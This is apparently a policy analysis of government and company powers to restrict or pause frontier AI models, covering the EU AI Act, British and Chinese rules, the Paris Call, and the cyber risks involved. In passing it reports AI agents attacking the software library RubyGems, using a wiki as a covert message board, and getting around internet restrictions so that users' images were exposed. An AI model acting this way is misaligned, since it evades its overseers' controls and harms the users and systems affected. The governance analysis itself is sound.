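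The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and will usually start by requesting documents. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, Article 91 lets it request a provider's technical documentation, risk assessments and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by sending the Office a "qualified alert", which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90* allows if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.

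Article 92 then allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the Office should be able to bring in independent experts to do the testing.

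Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). It can ask the provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. It can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk to the EU if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

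Only the clause on reducing risk mentions an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission could ask for a recall without first testing the model. That would help in an emergency, but a court would probably still want evidence, because EU measures must be proportionate to the danger.

Before requesting anything, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This procedure would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic could have offered the new safeguard classifier it built in June, and the Commission could have held the company to it while the model stayed on sale.

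The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick.

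Article 93 is incomplete as an emergency rule because it sets no deadline for the Commission to act and no date on which a restriction must end. The recital also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law, which normally guarantees a company at least ten working days to be heard before a decision. Officials can skip that wait in urgent cases. A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar most challenges to a provisional order.

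The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the recall power in Article 93. The official text marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none are in that article. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled.

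### Models that nobody sells in Europe

In April, when Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, CMS asked whether the EU had any authority over it. The AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market and, in some cases, to AI systems whose output people use in the EU. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a developer that had blocked European customers if somebody used its model to hack European computers. Anthropic could probably also have relied on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

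Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may be true in practice, since a developer that wants European customers has good reason to cooperate early. Anthropic and other companies that signed the EU's code of practice must also finish a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable. But the Commission would have a weak legal case for demanding access to a model that nobody had offered in Europe.

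Even a limited release can soon bring a model under the Act. EU law generally treats a product as on the market once a business supplies it to even one customer there, whether or not the customer pays. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries in June, and if any of the new members were EU companies, the exemption would have become harder to claim.

Even where the Commission clearly has the power to remove a model from the European market, an attacker in another country could keep using the model against European targets. Recalling an open-weight model would be even less effective, because the recall could not reach downloaded copies. Commerce's order in June was much cruder, but it took effect worldwide.

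### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to KIberblick, mainly firms that were not already in informal contact with the Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

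A more serious case followed on 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving these models "without undue delay", and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, would not say when the incident report had arrived.

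On 11 September researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI agents, this one in May on the software library RubyGems. When a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents the same day, he replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had done so, or that it had formally evaluated a model under Article 92. Four months is a short time to build a case against a company that is willing to talk, so this doesn't prove timidity. But the Commission is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, only slightly more than the American testing centre CAISI had. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported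 criticism of both the pace of enforcement and its resourcing.

The Office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may alert it sooner than developers do.

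### British testers need permission

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for hacking skill, for help with chemical and biological weapons, and for the strength of their safeguards. The institute has no statutory basis, and developers give it access voluntarily. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding. A company can therefore refuse to provide a model, or provide it and ignore the results.

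British ministers do not appear to have a power designed to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but no such law seems to be in force. The nearest substitute is probably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or earlier if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers might use them to order British networks to block a model, though the Act was written with floods and epidemics in mind, and ministers would have to show that their ordinary powers were not enough.

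The voluntary arrangement has worked better than its legal basis suggests. Developers get free testing by experts whose approval customers value, and the institute sees some models before their release. But Lutnick's order interrupted the institute's work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so British testers turned out to need the US government's consent as well as Anthropic's.

### What China would control, and what it would leave open

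On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical information networks, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

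The draft treats transferring a technology differently from letting people use it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install such a model in a customer's data centre in Malaysia, but the same customer could send questions to servers in China without a licence.

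| | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models from one company | 23 kinds of AI technology, from any exporter |
| Use through a website, app or API | Licence needed for every foreign user | Excluded |
| Deployment on servers abroad | Licence needed | Covered if the model contains restricted technology |
| Open-weight models | Not affected; neither model was open-weight | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for other open-source exports |
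| Stated danger | Use by foreign military intelligence | Loss of sensitive technology, and misuse such as self-modifying malware |
| Procedure | Private letter, binding at once | Public draft with a month for comments, but registration of some transfers at once |
| Duration | No end date; lifted after 18 days | No end date once final |

The Chinese approach avoids the legal problem raised by the American one because it does not depend on treating a model's answer as an export. It is also less burdensome for business, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and others can keep selling hosted access abroad, and companies had until 15 November to object to the draft. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

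But the draft is poorly suited to one of its stated purposes. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. A foreign criminal can get that kind of help through an API, which the draft does not restrict. A foreign laboratory could also use an API to distil a Chinese model. Excluding API access makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the underlying technology at home while its companies win customers abroad.

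Like the American export rules, China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. But it also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need a licence before it first published the weights of a restricted model. If the final rule works that way, it will apply before the weights become public, while a restriction can still succeed.

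The draft may not settle China's policy on hosted access. In July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions could hurt defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used one of Z.AI's GLM models to investigate the July break-in.

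### Approval before a launch in China

A company must do more paperwork to offer a model to the Chinese public than to offer it to customers abroad. Under rules on generative AI services that took effect in August 2023, it must complete a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. Officials can order a company to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

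China therefore has both a check before release and a power to stop a model afterwards. The assessment concentrates on the text a chatbot produces, especially banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into networks. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

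Neither the 2023 rules nor the October draft would require a Chinese company to get approval if it kept a powerful hacking model off the domestic market and sold API access only to foreigners. Other Chinese laws, including those against computer crime, would still apply, and an informal call from an official might well be enough to stop the company.

### Allies after the June shutdown

The June order did not distinguish between allied users, such as a British hospital, and hostile ones, such as a Russian spy. Allied governments had no right to a hearing or a warning. By July American diplomats were having to counter talk of a "kill switch". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said she would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. According to Uuk, the EU also backed a proposal from Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries signed,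 for an international body to monitor AI safety.

Companies had less ambitious plans. KIberblick advised German project managers to list "availability of the model in the EU" as a separate risk and to rehearse switching to a second provider or a model on their own servers. That is sensible for an AI office assistant, but a team that relies on a Mythos-class model to find flaws may have no equivalent to switch to.

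On 10 September the Commission said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could now use Mythos 5. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised this three months earlier, which would have been within days of the model's launch and of Lutnick's letter. Lutnick's order can explain only part of the delay, because he lifted it on 30 June. Brussels had been negotiating for access, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic was also coordinating foreign access with the US government, so either Anthropic or the US government may have been responsible for the rest of the delay.

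ENISA was also testing OpenAI's Astra by then. But *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that the agency was already a version behind on Anthropic's models, because the company had not opened Mythos 5.1 to the EU. One agency's access is also of limited help to Europe's hospitals and power companies, because ENISA can warn them about flaws in widely used software but can't search each of their networks.

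Britain got access to Mythos Preview much earlier, though for testing. The institute's staff learned how dangerous the model was, but their access did not let British banks and utilities use it to repair their systems. British organisations have been able to apply to use the Mythos models since October, but public reports do not show how many Anthropic has accepted.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them on video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added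 Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone the next day. (The Dutch list also leaves out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation.)

The most relevant promise in the Paris Call for an emergency is that developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model wherever they control it, including during training and internal use. The American AI Kill Switch Act would require much the same mechanisms, but it names an official who could order a company to use them, whereas the Paris Call leaves that decision to the developer. Developers make this commitment only for models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signers acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from such models and that the risk needs attention, but they do not agree on a remedy.

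Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so Britain's institute gets no new right of access. All signers are to work on common evaluation methods and publish non-sensitive results in a shared format. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

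The Call endorses rapid alerts between companies and governments about serious incidents. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department had been using such a system in June, British and EU officials might have learned of the jailbreak from an official message before they lost access to the models. But the Call only recognises the value of sharing such information and of "exploring" whether a new mechanism would help. It doesn't promise allies notice before a shutdown or access to restricted models afterwards.

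In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak. It has no deadlines or penalties, and no shared limit beyond which a company must stop. But the signers also make a stronger commitment, to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The EU has such standards and the Commission can enforce them, but the commitment has little effect in countries without any.

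The declaration also lacks the most important signatures, those of the United States, China, Google and Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The US and Chinese governments had set up their own dialogue in September, with a channel for reporting incidents that involve advanced AI. If the channel works, the two countries, which host most of the leading models, could use it to warn each other, though neither has agreed to act on the other's reports.

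## Company pauses in late 2026 and how much time a restriction buys

Anthropic stopped some of its work three weeks after signing the Paris Call. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also called for a law to slow AI development. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

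Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because it found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause has no end date, and lifting it depends on the classifiers improving.

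Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The start moved from November to January, at least six weeks later, to give the company time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and that customers can still use its current models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

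The release pause is the closest of these measures to a government's emergency order, because it keeps finished models from the public. (Johnson's article applies the six weeks to the release as well, but in the essay they apply only to pretraining.)

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would invite a whistleblower. Outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including staff from the testing group METR, have roughly the same access to its models as an employee. They could provide better evidence, provided they can publish what they see.

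Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process that prevents secretive decisions. That sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's leaked October draft, which would have required the Commerce Department to go to a judge first.

### Common limits and an antitrust suit

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, noted that the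 proposal gave the government no role and did not explain how anyone would enforce it (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. TechCrunch linked that pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got around its internet restrictions and exposed users' images.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should stop certain work and notify its competitors, which would stop related work too. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

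OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better than they can today. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that the number depends on how a company divides text into tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. Log-perplexity is a model's total prediction error on a text divided by the number of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total error of 700 on the same page, but one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. The first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.50, so the second looks much more advanced even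 though both predict the page equally well.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same text, and OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code. Pachocki conceded that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* says companies could easily game it. Even a perfect version would be a poor trigger for an emergency order, because it does not measure hacking skill.

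Agreements of this kind may also be illegal. In an earlier essay, published on 12 September, Amodei had argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

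The suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about OpenAI's common limits, even though a few approving posts on one day look like thin evidence of a binding deal. Under those limits, competitors would actually promise one another not to cross a line. Anthropic's own pauses are much safer legally because it decided on them alone. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman thought the companies could start without one. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem because the law would require companies to slow down.

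### Six weeks that may delay danger by three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that the pretraining delay in the November measures postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is so small because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the six weeks and use any better methods they find when the pretraining run begins.

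The waiting period does better. Lifland's estimates assume a company applies it to every new model while AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
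|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed six more generations of models before humans lose control, and multiplied by 14 days to get 84 days. He treated each wait as a complete standstill, which he knew was generous. In Gould and Bostock's version, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, so the same 14-day wait gains less than half as much time. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra "year or two" he had hoped to get from slowing down.

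All these forecasts rest on one model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. They also concern AI that can replace researchers and office workers, but a hospital worried about ransomware needs an estimate of when criminals will be able to use a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview does. Such models already exist, so delaying the next pretraining run won't keep criminals from using them. Restricting access to them will, but only until an equally good model is available elsewhere.

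### How far behind the open models are

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the lead over China also roughly indicates how long it takes for a dangerous ability to appear in an open-weight model. A Chinese company may keep its best model to itself, however, which would make the open-weight lag longer. Amodei is also not a neutral judge, since a comfortable lead makes it easier to argue that America has room to slow down. One commenter suspects that the lead is growing because Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to distil, but offers no measurements.

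For cyber skills, the lag may depend on how difficult the work is. Anthropic's tests in June found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so there was no lag for work of that difficulty. Models can differ sharply on harder work, as Mythos Preview and Anthropic's next-best model did in April's Firefox tests. An open-weight model six months behind on general benchmarks might therefore be nearly useless for such work, and its next release might be very good at it.

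The gap between American companies was short. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking by early September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a little sooner than Anthropic had expected a rival to catch up. An order that stops one company's model would therefore probably gain a few months at most if rivals can keep selling theirs. An order covering every American company might gain up to a year. A comparable open-weight model would permanently end the delay from either order, and the voluntary US review does not cover such models.

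### The falling price of an attack

Attackers must also be able to afford a model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For example, a key that would have taken about 2^128 steps to break would take about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker might manage. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

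In September, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If attacks got cheaper at the same rate, a search that cost $100,000 in July would cost about $28,000 six months later and $7,700 after a year. A ransomware gang can already find $100,000, so the main effect would be to let it try more targets. With $1 million, it could pay for 10 searches at the July price, 36 six months later and 130 after a year.

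This calculation could be badly wrong, partly because the rate it uses may be wrong. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a drop of more than 80-fold a year. At that rate, the HAWK search would cost about $1,200 after twelve months.

There are stronger reasons to expect a slower fall in cost. A benchmark consists of many questions with known answers, and developers have a strong incentive to make small, cheap models good at them. A cheap model can score 75% while failing all the hardest questions. Finding a new attack on a signature method may be like answering one of those questions, and if a model lacks the ability, running it a thousand times will not help. The human researcher's time also does not get 13 times cheaper. Finally, the $100,000 paid for a search that succeeded,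 whereas an attacker does not know beforehand which targets are weak and has to pay for the failed searches too.

For HAWK itself the price no longer matters, because Anthropic has published the attack and anyone can read it.

### What defenders can do with the time

HAWK's designers withdrew the method the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). This was close to the best case for a defence, because one small group was responsible for the method and nobody had put it into use, so there was nothing to patch.

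PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, was a much harder case. On 21 October its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says news of the flaws leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

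That is fairly reassuring, but it does not prove that five days were enough. Some of the biggest sites protected themselves by partly closing, which a shop or hospital cannot do for long. A careful intruder may also go unnoticed for months.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. Every site that has not yet installed the patch is then exposed. The Firefox tests, which used flaws already repaired, measured roughly this skill. A restriction on exploit-writing is therefore especially useful in the days and weeks after a fix comes out, while people are still installing it. Even a short restriction covers much of that period for a well-run website, but a hospital with old equipment may need far longer.

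Project Glasswing's first partners were finding nearly 180 serious flaws a day, and someone has to write a patch for each one before anyone can install it. Giving defenders more time helps only if they can repair flaws faster than their models find new ones.

A software maker usually gets 90 days to fix a flaw, so one that learned of a flaw on the first day of a six-week restriction could still be working on the repair when the restriction ended. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover two to four 90-day periods, enough for several rounds of repairs to a browser or an operating system, but not enough to replace a weak cryptographic method that thousands of products share.

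### Who loses more time, attackers or defenders

Critics can argue that restrictions mostly delay the people who obey them. A criminal can use an open-weight model, a stolen account or a jailbreak, while a hospital's security contractor has to apply and wait. Hugging Face's investigators ran into the same problem in July, when hosted models refused to help them. The PHP case also supports the critics, because researchers found those two flaws by using strong models. Without that access, the flaws might have remained until an attacker found them.

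The reply is that attackers need less time than defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it the same night, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. If both get a new model on the same day, the attacker benefits first. Early access for defenders is meant to correct this, and a company can still give the model to vetted users while it pauses general release. The PHP case also fits this argument, because the researchers found the flaw before attackers did and a patch was available to everyone before any mass attack.

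The critics are less persuasive about a restriction that lets in the people who maintain widely used software than about a total shutdown like the one in June, which took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as everyone else. The value of such a restriction depends largely on how many defenders get access and whether they have enough staff to fix the flaws the model finds. Those repairs won't help a water utility with its own custom program. If the utility can't use the model itself, the program will have the same flaws when the restriction ends as when it began.
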